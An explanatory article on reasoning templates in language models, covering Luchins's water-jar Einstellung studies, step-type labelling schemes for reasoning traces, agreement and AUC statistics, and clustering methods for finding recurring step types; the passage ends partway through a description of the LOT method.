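# Reasoning templates in language models: how recurring argument shapes are detected and how they affect answers

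## What a reasoning template is and what would show that a model uses one

A reasoning template is a form of reasoning that recurs across problems with different content. Completing the square is an example, because the same steps solve quadratic equations with different numbers. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text from enormous collections of human writing, which contain many such templates, from textbook proofs to riddles printed with their answers. The working that a model writes often has the same shape from one problem to the next. That shape may be the method by which the model finds its answers, or it may be a habit of presentation that has little effect on them. Even when it is the method, it can be the wrong one for the problem.

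### Traces, reasoning models and activations

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The reasoning it writes before an answer can therefore affect the answer. This written reasoning is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes it as a stream of synthetic text that a model emits on the way to answering a complex query.

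Most language models will write a short trace if the user asks them to think step by step. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long trace before it answers. OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, both from 2025, are examples. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* that users can turn Qwen3's long trace on or off. Researchers can therefore compare the same model's answers with and without it.

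Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token, which the next layer takes as input. This computation produces the trace, but the trace may omit or misdescribe the part of the computation that determined the answer. For instance, a model could get its answer from memory of a similar problem and still write a derivation before it.

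### Four kinds of template

The smallest kind of template is the step type, the job that one sentence or short passage does in a piece of reasoning. Step types include setting a goal, drawing an inference and backtracking. "That gives a negative length, so go back to the second equation" is backtracking, and a similar step in a problem about train timetables would be the same type.

A strategy is the overall method used on a problem. One solver may look for two whole numbers with sum 13 and product 36 by trying each pair that adds up to 13 until they find 4 and 9. Another may work backward from the final position of a sliding-block puzzle. Both will set goals, infer and check, so counting the steps of each type does not by itself reveal the strategy.

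An argument form is a pattern of premises and conclusion with slots for content. "All mammals breathe air; whales are mammals; so whales breathe air" has the same form as "All metals conduct electricity; copper is a metal; so copper conducts electricity." Some forms are looser, such as the appeal to expert opinion, one of the argumentation schemes that the philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued. It has slots for an expert, a field and a claim, and further facts about the expert can defeat an argument of this form.

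A remembered solution is the known solution to a familiar problem, which the solver repeats when a similar-looking problem appears. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a riddle in which a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. A model trained on many copies of the riddle can give this answer without working anything out, and may give it again when the cowboy leaves on Monday, even though the dates then need no explanation.

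The boundaries between the kinds are not sharp. A well-known experiment on people shows that a strategy somebody has used forty times in a row starts to look a lot like a remembered solution.

### The water-jar problems

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published a study of people solving arithmetic puzzles about water. The solver has three unmarked jars, A, B and C, of known capacity, and has to measure out a target amount by filling jars and pouring from one to another. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill B, then pour off enough to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. The formula is B − A − 2C. The same formula solves the next few problems, which use different numbers, but then the problems change without warning.

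| Jars A, B, C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | A − C gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

The template helps with jars of 21, 127 and 3. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, timed students on such problems. Students given only one practice problem took about 32 seconds to solve it, while those given forty took about 18 seconds on the last. Nearly all the students answered correctly. *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026) found a similar benefit with other puzzles. Its participants improved more in accuracy and speed when the type of problem repeated from trial to trial.

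With jars of 23, 49 and 3, the template still reaches 20, but it takes more steps than filling A and pouring off C. Most people in Luchins's original experiment used the longer method anyway. Luchins and Luchins (1996), in *Einstellungs-Effekte*, describe 79 college students who had used the formula on the last two practice problems. On the two problems that allowed both methods, 82% of these students' answers used the longer one.

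With jars of 28, 76 and 3, the template gives 42 instead of 25. The short method works and the arithmetic is easy, yet 56% of the same students did not solve the problem within the two and a half minutes allowed. Those who solved it had seen the short method work, but 64% of the group's answers to the next two problems, which again permitted either method, used the long method again.

Luchins called this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set or attitude. A familiar method comes to mind and keeps the solver from finding a better one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet recall in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that a control group who saw only the last problem solved it quickly, so the problem's difficulty alone does not explain the effect.

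Crooks and McNeil varied the amount of practice. After excluding people who already knew the puzzle, they randomly assigned 81 students to 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems. Without practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first two problems that allowed it, compared with 22% after one practice problem and 7% after forty. On the problem where the long formula fails, the success rate was 95% without practice and 43% after forty problems. None of the students given ten practice problems used the short method on both earlier problems, but all of them found it on the problem where the long formula fails. The groups were small (fewer than fourteen people on average), but this result is a reason not to treat a preference for a template as proof of an inability to leave it.

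Template reliance is the extent to which an answer follows a template even when the problem no longer fits it, and should therefore be measured on problems like the one with 28, 76 and 3. In *Mind the Trap*, Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012) built a "rigidity score" for a study of meditation. It adds a point for each later problem solved with the long formula, and a point for each problem that requires the short method and takes more than a minute to solve. The score suits their purpose, but it combines wasted effort with failure. That difference matters a good deal for a language model, because a user who gets a correct answer by a roundabout route has lost little.

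The effect also varies in size. When Luchins and Luchins repeated the experiment in the 1990s with students at a technical university, they compared the 1942 group with 54 students who had also used the formula on the last practice problems. Only 14% of the 54 students failed the problem that required the short method. The Luchinses offered several possible explanations, including more mathematical students, less drill in schools and the fame of the puzzle, but did not settle on one. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave chess players positions in which the familiar move was a blunder, and all of the experts and most of the novices avoided it.

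### Templates are part of reasoning

Applying a template can be part of reasoning, though the water jars might suggest that a solver does only one or the other. Proof by contradiction is a template, and so is proof by induction, in which a mathematician shows that a statement holds for the number 1 and that if it holds for any number it holds for the next, then concludes that it holds for all. Nobody thinks less of a proof because its outline is two thousand years old. Bilalić and colleagues similarly argue that without familiar patterns people would have to treat every situation as new, and that searching for alternatives is usually a waste when an adequate solution is at hand.

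A template has to fit the problem it is applied to. A classroom joke uses induction to "prove" that all horses are the same colour. One horse is the same colour as itself. For a larger group, assume that the horses in any smaller group match. Leave out one horse and the rest match; leave out a different one and the rest match again, so they all match. The proof has the correct form, but the step fails at two horses, because the two remainders have no horse in common. Somebody who checks the step at small numbers will catch the error. Similarly, a solver who tries B − A − 2C on jars of 28, 76 and 3 and notices that it gives 42, not the required amount, has used a template and reasoned well.

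A language model's use of a standard method is therefore not in itself a fault. To show a fault, a study has to include problems on which the method gives the wrong answer, or at least a worse one.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Suppose a researcher reads fifty reasoning traces and finds that forty of them work backward from the goal. The researcher might summarize this as "the model reasons by working backward". That could mean that this form recurs in the text, that the model's computation follows it, or that the answer depends on it. Any of these claims can be true while another is false, and testing them requires different studies.

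Recurrence in the text is the easiest to establish. People or other models can label the steps in a large number of traces, or an algorithm can group similar passages without a list of labels. The labels have to mean the same thing to different labellers, and the pattern has to turn up more often than it would by chance. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) makes this comparison with chance for final answers instead of traces. Models received each puzzle 32 times, and every puzzle had several valid solutions. For puzzles with two, the more frequent solution made up 78–88% of the valid answers. An even-handed choice would give 57%, rather than 50%, because random variation puts one solution ahead. So the models have strong defaults. However, all the answers counted are correct, and the regularity alone is not evidence of how a model arrived at them.

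To show that an answer depends on a template, a researcher has to change something and see whether the answer changes with it. Crooks and McNeil did this with people by assigning practice at random. For models, one can alter the problem, put a template into the prompt, or train two copies of a model on different material. *Many Solutions, One Answer* renamed the values in its puzzles so that the solution formerly first in name order came as late as possible. Pairs of models then switched to the same new default on 64–75% of problems, against 22–27% by chance, which shows that the labels influenced their choice.

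Without such a comparison, researchers can easily see dependence where there is none. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tried an early version of Luchins's design on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. They used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the solver can ignore the 7s, and put longer sums before them in some conditions. When the models wrote out their steps, correct solutions took three steps whether or not the longer sums came first. Haq and colleagues read the three steps as a sign of mental set, but a mental set is an effect of earlier problems, which made no difference to the count here. Each condition also had only six problems, too few to detect a modest effect on accuracy.

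Jang and colleagues changed well-known problems so that the usual solution no longer applied, then measured what share of the paragraphs in a trace resembled the old solution more than the new one. They counted only attempts in which the model seemed to have understood the changed conditions. Accuracy hardly changed until that share reached about 40%, then fell steeply. A trace can evidently contain a fair amount of the wrong template and still end in the right answer. It is harder to tell whether the familiar paragraphs cause the errors above 40%, since a model already on its way to the old answer would also write more of them.

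Conversely, an answer can depend on a template that barely appears in the text. Fascendini and colleagues switched off extended reasoning and asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, so there was almost no trace to label. They could still find signs of remembered solutions by checking which riddles a model could recite and comparing its accuracy on those riddles with its accuracy on altered copies.

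Neither a trace nor a list of answers can settle the claim about computation. Fascendini and colleagues cite an old point by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, that a correct output proves a system can produce the answer but reveals little about how. A chess study by Bilalić and colleagues illustrates this. They gave strong players a position with a famous five-move checkmate and a less familiar one in three moves. The players quickly found the famous one and then said they were looking for something shorter, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that belonged to the solution they already had. None of them found the shorter mate, although every player in another group found it when the experimenters had moved one piece to rule out the familiar one.

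The players were presumably sincere, but their account of what they were doing was wrong, and it took a measurement other than their words to discover this. The explanation for their behaviour does not apply to every case of rigid behaviour. *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* concluded, from a different task, that people who stuck to a learnt method were able to detect the alternative and that much depended on their willingness to explore it. Answers alone therefore cannot show whether a person failed to see the shorter method or saw it and did not care to try it.

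Researchers can use tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders to look for traces of a template in a model's activations, for instance a signal that the model is about to backtrack. Finding such a trace shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations while the model is working and see whether the reasoning and the answer change.

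## Labelling reasoning traces with a fixed list of step types

The most direct way to find recurring forms in written reasoning is to write a list of step types in advance and label every step in a large collection of traces. Psychologists have long used this method to analyse recordings of people thinking aloud. A language model can now do most of the labelling, so a study can cover hundreds of thousands of steps.

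Four recent studies based their lists on different sources. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) uses 28 elements gathered from cognitive science. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses the episodes, or stages, that the mathematics educator Alan Schoenfeld identified in videotapes of people solving problems. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines 17 categories of its own, drawing on logic, psychology and education. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2026) uses Bloom's scheme from education, which ranks thinking in six levels from remembering to creating.

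### From a trace to a set of labels

Researchers first split each trace into units. Li, Fan and colleagues labelled single sentences. Chen and colleagues used the model's own paragraph breaks, and 82% of the paragraphs needed only one label. Splitting a sample of 100 traces into sentences instead gave them about 1.6 times as many units. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues let a language model choose where to split, because one thought can run over several sentences. In *Cognitive Foundations*, units can overlap because the labeller marks the relevant passages for each element separately.

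How a researcher divides a trace into steps affects the results. A calculation spread over ten short sentences counts as ten steps if each sentence is labelled, and perhaps as one if each paragraph is.

The next step is to define each label, with examples and rules for doubtful cases. For example, "Let me see whether this approach still makes sense" could be a check on one result or a judgement about the whole attempt. *Cognitive Foundations* labels the first "verification" and the second "evaluation". In the Bloom instructions, "remember" applies only to text that repeats a fact without interpreting it, and the labeller must choose the higher level when one kind of thinking contains another.

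People then label a sample, and a language model labels the rest from the same definitions. Li, Fan and colleagues gave GPT-5 their guide, the preceding sentences and the labels of those sentences, and asked it to give a reason for each label. Chen and colleagues had a model turn the differences between its labels and the experts' into tips for the labelling prompt, then kept the versions of the prompt that produced labels closest to the experts'.

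Once every unit has a label, the researcher can count how often each type occurs and where in the trace it tends to appear. To study order, the researcher can treat the trace as a finite-state model, in which each label is a state and the solver moves from one state to the next. A trace labelled read, analyse, explore, analyse, implement, verify, answer contains six moves, one of them from explore to analyse. With eight labels, there are 64 possible moves, including moves from a label to itself. This method records only neighbouring pairs, so, like a simple count of steps, it can miss the overall strategy.

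### Cohen's kappa

Simple percentages overstate agreement when a few labels are very common. Suppose that two people sort the same sentences into inferring, checking and planning. The first uses these labels for 50%, 30% and 20% of the sentences, and the second for 40%, 30% and 30%. If both handed out labels at random in these proportions, they would still agree on 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.35 of the sentences. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

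κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agree on 80% of the sentences, kappa is (0.80 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.69. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

An overall kappa can be high even when agreement on rare labels is low. Chen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 for all labels pooled, but 0.59 when they average over the categories, which gives rare and common categories equal weight. Agreement was low for some of the rarer kinds of reflection, such as identifying the cause of an error.

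Kappa also measures agreement only on decisions the labellers made separately. In the Bloom study, two people and the language model Llama 3.3 agreed on labels with a kappa of 0.89 to 0.92, but this comparison did not cover where to cut the trace. One author reviewed the cuts in 50 traces, with no second person's judgement for comparison.

### Twenty-eight elements in people and models

*Cognitive Foundations* sorts its 28 elements into four groups. Four elements are properties of valid reasoning, such as logical coherence. Five concern control over one's own thinking, such as self-awareness and goal management. Seven are ways of organising information, such as in a sequence or by cause and effect. The other twelve are operations, including verification, backtracking and forward chaining (reasoning from known facts towards the goal).

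Only some of these are step types, meaning that they describe the function of a single passage. Logical coherence is a property of a whole stretch of reasoning, and backward chaining, or working back from the goal to what it requires, is closer to a strategy.

The study covers 192,212 traces from 18 models. Sixteen text models wrote 169,552 of them, on 10,597 problems, and an audio model wrote 4,660. The remaining 18,000 come from a published dataset of image problems with curated traces, which the study counts as the eighteenth model. GPT-4.1 scored each element in each trace as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present).

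To compare models with people, Li, Kargupta and colleagues wrote 30 problems that need no special knowledge. Ten were story problems that required a calculation, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were case analyses without a single correct answer. One diagnosis problem concerned a friend who takes a day or two to answer text messages but is attentive in person. The researchers collected 1,346 usable think-aloud recordings from 236 people. Fifteen of the text models solved each problem once, so the comparison uses only 450 model traces rather than the whole collection.

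Longer traces contain more elements, and the model traces had a median of 475 words, compared with 326 for people. The researchers therefore multiplied each score by log(368) / log(number of words), where 368 is the median word count of all the traces. This reduces a score of 2 in a 1,000-word trace to about 1.7.

After this adjustment, 25 of the 28 elements still scored higher in the models. Sequential organisation, or putting steps in an order that matters, scored 67% higher. Context awareness scored 22% higher in people, and self-awareness 7.5% higher. Some of the difference may come from comparing speech with writing. People who think aloud tend to skip well-practised steps, as Li, Kargupta and colleagues acknowledge, while a model's trace includes many of them.

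The profiles of models and people also changed differently across problem types. From story problems to case analyses, the verification score fell by 0.76 in models and 0.16 in people, while goal management fell by 0.38 in models and rose slightly in people. Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models learnt to check their work during training on problems with verifiable answers, which would explain why they check less when there is no such answer.

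People's reasoning revealed wrong answers more clearly than models' reasoning did. Logical coherence averaged 1.81 in people's correct recordings and 1.02 in their incorrect ones. In model traces it was close to 2 in both cases, so a reader who judges a model's trace by its coherence will miss many errors. Verification distinguished the two kinds of model trace better, averaging 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones.

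In the large collection, forward chaining was the most common first element, opening 36% of the traces on algorithmic problems, which have a fixed procedure, and 45% of those on diagnosis-solution problems. The sequence most closely linked to correct answers began instead with selective attention, or picking out the features that matter. Li, Kargupta and colleagues conclude that models typically start building a solution before they have represented the problem. They later used the successful sequences to write instructions for models.

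Those percentages also mean that most traces did not open with forward chaining. The researchers built the successful sequence by starting with the opening element most closely linked to success, then repeatedly adding the next element with the closest link, so perhaps no single trace followed the whole sequence. On the ten story problems, the successful sequences of both people and models began with forward chaining.

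It is also hard to judge how accurate the labels are, because the researchers report no agreement figure for the labels on the traces. Two people labelled pilot recordings, and the researchers used these labels to improve GPT-4.1's instructions. The paper's figure of 0.593 measures agreement on a separate task, labelling research papers.

### Three shorter lists

| Study | List | Sample | Kappa against people | Pattern in correct traces |
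|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Kargupta and colleagues | 28 elements | 192,212 traces, 1,346 human recordings | None reported for traces | More verification, selective attention and forward chaining |
| Li, Fan and colleagues | 8 episodes | 410,991 sentences, 15 models, 100 problems | 0.83 | Exploring leads to monitoring or analysis |
| Chen and colleagues | 17 categories | 277,534 paragraphs, mainly from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 pooled, 0.59 averaged | More recapping, fewer guesses and analogies |
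| Zoumpoulidi and colleagues | 6 levels | 7 models, 3,138 problems | 0.91–0.92, labels only | Applying leads to evaluating |

Schoenfeld's list has seven episodes: reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying and monitoring. Li, Fan and colleagues added an eighth for giving the answer. In their sample, Qwen3-32B spent 37% of its tokens on implementing and 12% on exploring with its long trace, compared with 66% and 1% without it. Implementing took more tokens in the long trace, about 4,800 per problem against 1,700, but its share fell because the other episodes grew more.

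Li, Fan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 500 traces from five reasoning models, giving each feature a weight for predicting a correct answer. The features were measures of length, the share of each episode and the 64 possible moves. The share of exploring had the most negative weight, −0.54. Moves from exploring to monitoring and from exploring to analysing had positive weights, 0.41 and 0.31, whereas a move from exploring straight to the answer had a weight of −0.41. Exploration seems to go with correct answers when the model then assesses its progress. A move from exploring to verifying also had a negative weight, which Li, Fan and colleagues interpret as checking an idea before it is clear enough to check.

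The seventeen categories divide reflection and suggestion more finely. Using them, Chen and colleagues found that traces ending in a wrong answer contained more hypotheses and recalled analogies. Both also came later in these traces, with hypotheses appearing on average 47% of the way through incorrect traces and 35% of the way through correct ones. This timing suggests that models may turn to such guesses after their first attempts have failed. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had to count the ways of filling a Sudoku-like grid. It recalled a formula for a different grid, guessed another for the one in the question, accepted the guess "for now", and eventually gave a wrong answer.

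The human labels cover only 30 traces, so they give these results little independent support. For hypotheses, analogies, recapping and self-monitoring, the intervals for the difference between correct and incorrect traces all include zero. Chen and colleagues point out that the differences found with machine labels lie inside these intervals, but the intervals are wide enough to be consistent with no difference as well. The evidence on recapping is even weaker, because the gap is more than four percentage points in the text but 1.1 in the table comparing human and machine labels.

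Chen and colleagues' analysis of double-checking is easier to interpret, because it compares answers before and after the check. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, corrected none and changed three correct answers to wrong ones. The researchers then took 62 failed checks, cut each trace after the wrong answer, and prompted the model to find the cause of its error and adjust its strategy. This corrected 43 of them. Some might have been corrected on any second attempt, so the figure does not measure the benefit of the prompt alone.

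In the Bloom study, applying a procedure was the most common level for six of the seven models, and creating made up less than 1% of the steps for every model. To analyse correctness, Zoumpoulidi and colleagues selected 9,132 traces, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones for each model and dataset. Among the moves between levels, applying followed by evaluating had the largest positive weight. Moves between analysing and evaluating had negative weights in both directions.

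### Where the list makes the finding

Two studies, one using Schoenfeld's episodes and the other Bloom's levels, found a similar order of steps in mathematical traces. Reading or remembering comes early, implementing or applying takes up the middle, and verifying or evaluating increases towards the end. The studies used different problems, units and labelling models, so this order is unlikely to come from the wording of one list.

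How the start of a trace is labelled depends on the list. On Schoenfeld's list the opening is mostly reading, analysing and planning, and on Bloom's it is largely remembering and understanding. These openings look like representing the problem, which according to *Cognitive Foundations* models typically fail to do first. But the 28 elements include no label for reading or restating a problem. If a trace opens by repeating the question, the labeller has to put that sentence under another element or leave it out, and the first element may then be the calculation that follows. Selective attention also requires more than repetition, since the solver has to separate the relevant details from the rest. Whether models represent a problem before solving it therefore depends partly on whether restating the problem counts as representing it.

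Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning has a similar mix of step types to the other reasoning models under Schoenfeld's list, but not under Bloom's, where remembering makes up 28% of its steps, compared with 9–14% for the other six models. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues read some of its traces and found that they often end by repeating the final answer and the required format, which Bloom's list classes as remembering. This repetition explains at least part of the high figure. Li, Fan and colleagues measured shares in tokens, so a run of short repeated sentences would count for less in their results.

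The same two studies also give different results for smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On Schoenfeld's list, the 7-billion-parameter version has a similar mix of steps to DeepSeek-R1, with 36% implementing in both and 12% verifying compared with DeepSeek-R1's 10%. On Bloom's list, it applies procedures more than DeepSeek-R1 (44% against 33%) and evaluates less (14% against 19%). The studies used different problems and units, which could account for some of the disagreement, so it can't be attributed to the definitions alone.

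Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the list by merging their seventeen categories into five groups and repeating the analysis. The group containing hypotheses and analogies no longer differed significantly between correct and incorrect traces, because it also included strategic planning and changes of direction, which hid the difference.

Checking steps show a similar problem. Some form of checking was associated with correct answers on three of the lists, but on the seventeen-category list, self-monitoring was slightly more common in incorrect traces. That label covers any review of earlier reasoning, including double-checks that repeat an argument without finding an error.

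### Text, difficulty and length

A label describes what the text appears to do. If a model writes "Let me verify this" and repeats the same calculation, the step looks like verification whether or not the model could have changed its answer at that point. Chen and colleagues therefore use their categories to describe observable behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism behind it. Better agreement between labellers would not reveal that mechanism, because they all read the same text.

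Links between step types and correct answers may partly reflect how hard the problems are. Models make more errors on hard problems, and they may also explore, backtrack and analyse more. In the Bloom study, analysing was more common on competition problems than on primary-school ones, and it had a small negative weight for correctness. Balancing correct and incorrect traces removed differences between whole datasets, but problems within a dataset still vary in difficulty. Analysing may therefore have a negative weight only because models do more of it on problems they find hard.

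Differences in problem type can distort comparisons in the same way. On the 30 problems in *Cognitive Foundations*, models verified much more in correct traces than in incorrect ones, but they also verified much more on story problems than on case analyses. The comparison of correct and incorrect traces pools all the problems, so part of the difference may come from which types of problem the models got wrong. The results for backtracking changed sharply between sets of problems. Its average score on these 30 problems was 0.34 in correct model traces and 0.13 in incorrect ones, but on the algorithmic problems in the large collection it was associated with failure.

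Length also accounts for much of the features' predictive power. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues compared their full set of features with token count alone, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is chance). Length alone reached 0.613. Adding the share of each level and the moves between levels raised this to 0.676, so the labels contain some information that length does not, but accuracy rose only from 62.3% to 63.1%.

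Comparing several attempts by the same model at the same problem would be better, because it would hold difficulty constant. It would still not show whether exploration causes errors, because a model may explore more after an attempt has already gone wrong.

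## Finding recurring patterns without a fixed list

With a fixed list, researchers can find only the patterns someone thought to include. They can instead have an algorithm group similar passages from the reasoning traces, or ask a language model to describe the patterns it finds. They still have to choose which part of the text to compare and how many groups to make, and those choices can affect the result as much as the wording of a list does.

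### Seven step types from sentence openings

*Systematic Diagnosis of Brittle Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) grouped every sentence in a set of traces by overall meaning. One group was "calculating total costs", which describes the sentences' topic rather than a step that could recur in a geometry proof. Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, used only the first three words of each sentence, which depend less on the topic.

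Researchers collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight sets of problems, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming. They kept a three-word sentence opening if it appeared in at least 100 traces and at least three of the problem sets, and if all three words were among the 2,000 most common in the collection. These filters keep "Let me check" but remove "the double bond", which is frequent in chemistry traces. This left 5,464 openings. Each sentence that starts with one of them begins a new step, which continues until the next such sentence.

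To sort the openings into types, Lee and colleagues converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for phrases with similar meanings. They then divided the openings into K groups using the K-means algorithm. It starts with K centres, assigns each opening to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

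The researcher has to choose the number of groups, K. Lee and colleagues tried every K from 6 to 11 and compared the groups with labels from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was highest with seven groups (0.693), but nine groups came close (0.648). Seven is therefore a convenient number for this collection, and there is no reason to think that reasoning has exactly seven step types.

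Labelling a new trace requires only a table of openings and their groups. Here is an invented trace for a problem that asks for two whole numbers with sum 13 and product 36:

| Step in the trace | Step type |
|---|---|
| The question is which two whole numbers have sum 13 and product 36. | Grounding: states the given facts |
| We need to find a pair that divides 36 exactly. | Constraining: identifies a requirement |
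| So perhaps they are 3 and 12. | Hypothesizing: tries a possibility |
| Wait, no, that pair adds up to 15. | Backtracking: signals an error |
| Let me check 4 and 9. 4 + 9 = 13 and 4 × 9 = 36. | Initiating: starts a new operation |
| But the problem does not say which number comes first. | Qualifying: raises a complication |
| So the answer is 4 and 9, in either order. | Inferring: draws a conclusion |

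The fifth step contains two sentences because "4 + 9 = 13" does not start with a listed opening. The program labels each step only by its opening, so "Let me check 4 and 9" would get the same label even if the sum that followed were wrong.

Lee and colleagues call initiating, grounding, constraining and inferring "committal" steps because they carry the solution forward. They call qualifying, hypothesizing and backtracking "reflective" steps. All seven types appeared in every model's traces.

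Three language models then each labelled 350 steps, using the name and description of each type and its twelve most common openings. They chose the same type as the program for 70–76% of the steps, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. However, the steps included their opening words, so a model could do well by matching those words to the examples. The result shows that the names suit the openings, but not that the steps perform the named functions.

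### AUC and within-problem AUC

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the step types predict correct answers, using AUC as the Bloom study did. AUC is the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect trace in which the correct trace scores higher, with a tie counting as half. If three correct traces score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct trace scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score that is the same for every trace has an AUC of 0.5.

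A score can reach a high AUC just by separating easy problems from hard ones. For example, an easy problem might have nine correct traces out of ten, and a hard problem one out of ten. Scoring every trace on the easy problem 1 and every trace on the hard one 0 gives an AUC of 0.90, even though correct and incorrect traces on the same problem get the same score. Within-problem AUC avoids this by calculating the AUC separately for each problem and averaging the results, which gives 0.5 in this example.

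A small neural network that received only the sequence of step types as input reached a within-problem AUC of 0.701 on six of the problem sets and 0.801 on AIME, a mathematics competition. Trace length gave 0.507, and the number of steps beginning with "wait" gave 0.600. Asking the model that wrote the trace whether its reasoning was correct gave 0.512, hardly better than chance.

Within-problem AUC controls for problem difficulty but not for differences between models. All 12 models attempted each problem, up to five times each, and some were better than others. A network that recognised the stronger models by their style would score above 0.5 even if it could not distinguish a model's good attempts from its bad ones. The network already reached 0.605 after the first tenth of a trace, which could be due to model style or to early confusion. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the frequencies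 of the step types partly reflect the habits of particular models.

Grading errors may also affect the figures. Lee and colleagues print a trace on the equation x⁴ + 5x³ + 9x² − x − 14 = 0 and mark it incorrect, although it correctly concludes that the only integer roots are 1 and −2. The grader may have rejected the form of the final answer.

### Easy and hard problems

The balance between committal and reflective steps predicted correctness on easy problems but not on hard ones. Lee and colleagues called a problem easy if more than two-thirds of the models solved it and hard if fewer than a third did. They measured this balance by subtracting the percentage of reflective steps from the percentage of committal ones. On easy problems, the difference averaged 44.2 points in correct traces and 7.5 in incorrect traces, and it predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.76. On hard problems, the averages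 were 30.4 and 34.9, and the AUC was 0.48, about the same as chance.

Lee and colleagues conclude that reflection harms performance on easy problems and may help on hard ones. The figures do not establish that reflection causes the harm, because a model may reflect more once an attempt has gone wrong. They are also ordinary AUCs, which do not adjust for the remaining differences between problems or for differences between models.

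The evidence that reflection helps on hard problems comes mainly from the last part of the traces. In that part, incorrect traces contained more inferring relative to hypothesizing than correct ones did, and the gap grew to 6.6 percentage points by the end. This could mean that continuing to consider possibilities helps, or that models that can't solve a problem eventually settle for an answer. Across all problems, hypothesizing was more common in incorrect traces, as it was in the study with seventeen fixed categories.

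### How local backtracking is

In the invented trace, "Wait, no" rejects one pair of numbers but keeps the method of trying pairs. Most backtracking in real traces seems to be at least this limited. Lee and colleagues took 1,294 backtracking steps from answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each step, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the full trace and asked it to judge how much the model that wrote it was reconsidering.

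In 85.4% of cases the model only rechecked a local detail, such as a calculation or a fact. In 12.8% it reconsidered a particular case or part of the problem, and in 1.6% it switched strategies. The results for 192 hypothesizing steps were similar, with 80.2% local and 1.6% changing the strategy. Counting every "wait" as a change of strategy would therefore greatly overestimate how often models switch.

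These percentages are shares of steps, not traces. At a rate of 1.6%, a trace with 50 backtracking steps would contain 0.8 changes of strategy on average. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) instead counted traces, and found a change of strategy in about 6.3% of over a million traces from fairly small Qwen2.5 and Llama models working on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. Those traces were generally less accurate. The count may be low, because a filter first searched each trace for cue phrases, and any change of method made without such a phrase was missed.

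### Patterns proposed by a language model

Some patterns, such as solving an algebra problem by writing a computer program, can't be detected from the first three words of a trace. In *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a language model read whole traces and describe how they differ. Their method, the LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy (LOT), keeps adding patterns until they are good enough to identify which of two models wrote a trace. An earlier method, *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025), also had a model propose ways of describing traces, such as whether the reasoning is top-down or bottom-up, and then merged similar proposals by clustering.

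In LOT, Llama 3.3 first reads two models' traces on the same question, names the patterns that distinguish them, and defines each in words. It then records whether, or how often, each pattern occurs in further traces. A logistic regression learns from these records to predict which model wrote a trace. When it gets a new pair wrong, Llama 3.3 reads that pair with the correct names attached and proposes more patterns. The process stops after 20 consecutive rounds without a change, or when it reaches a limit on the number of traces. The researchers gave the models code names such as "Omelet" so that Llama 3.3 could not rely on what it already knew about them.

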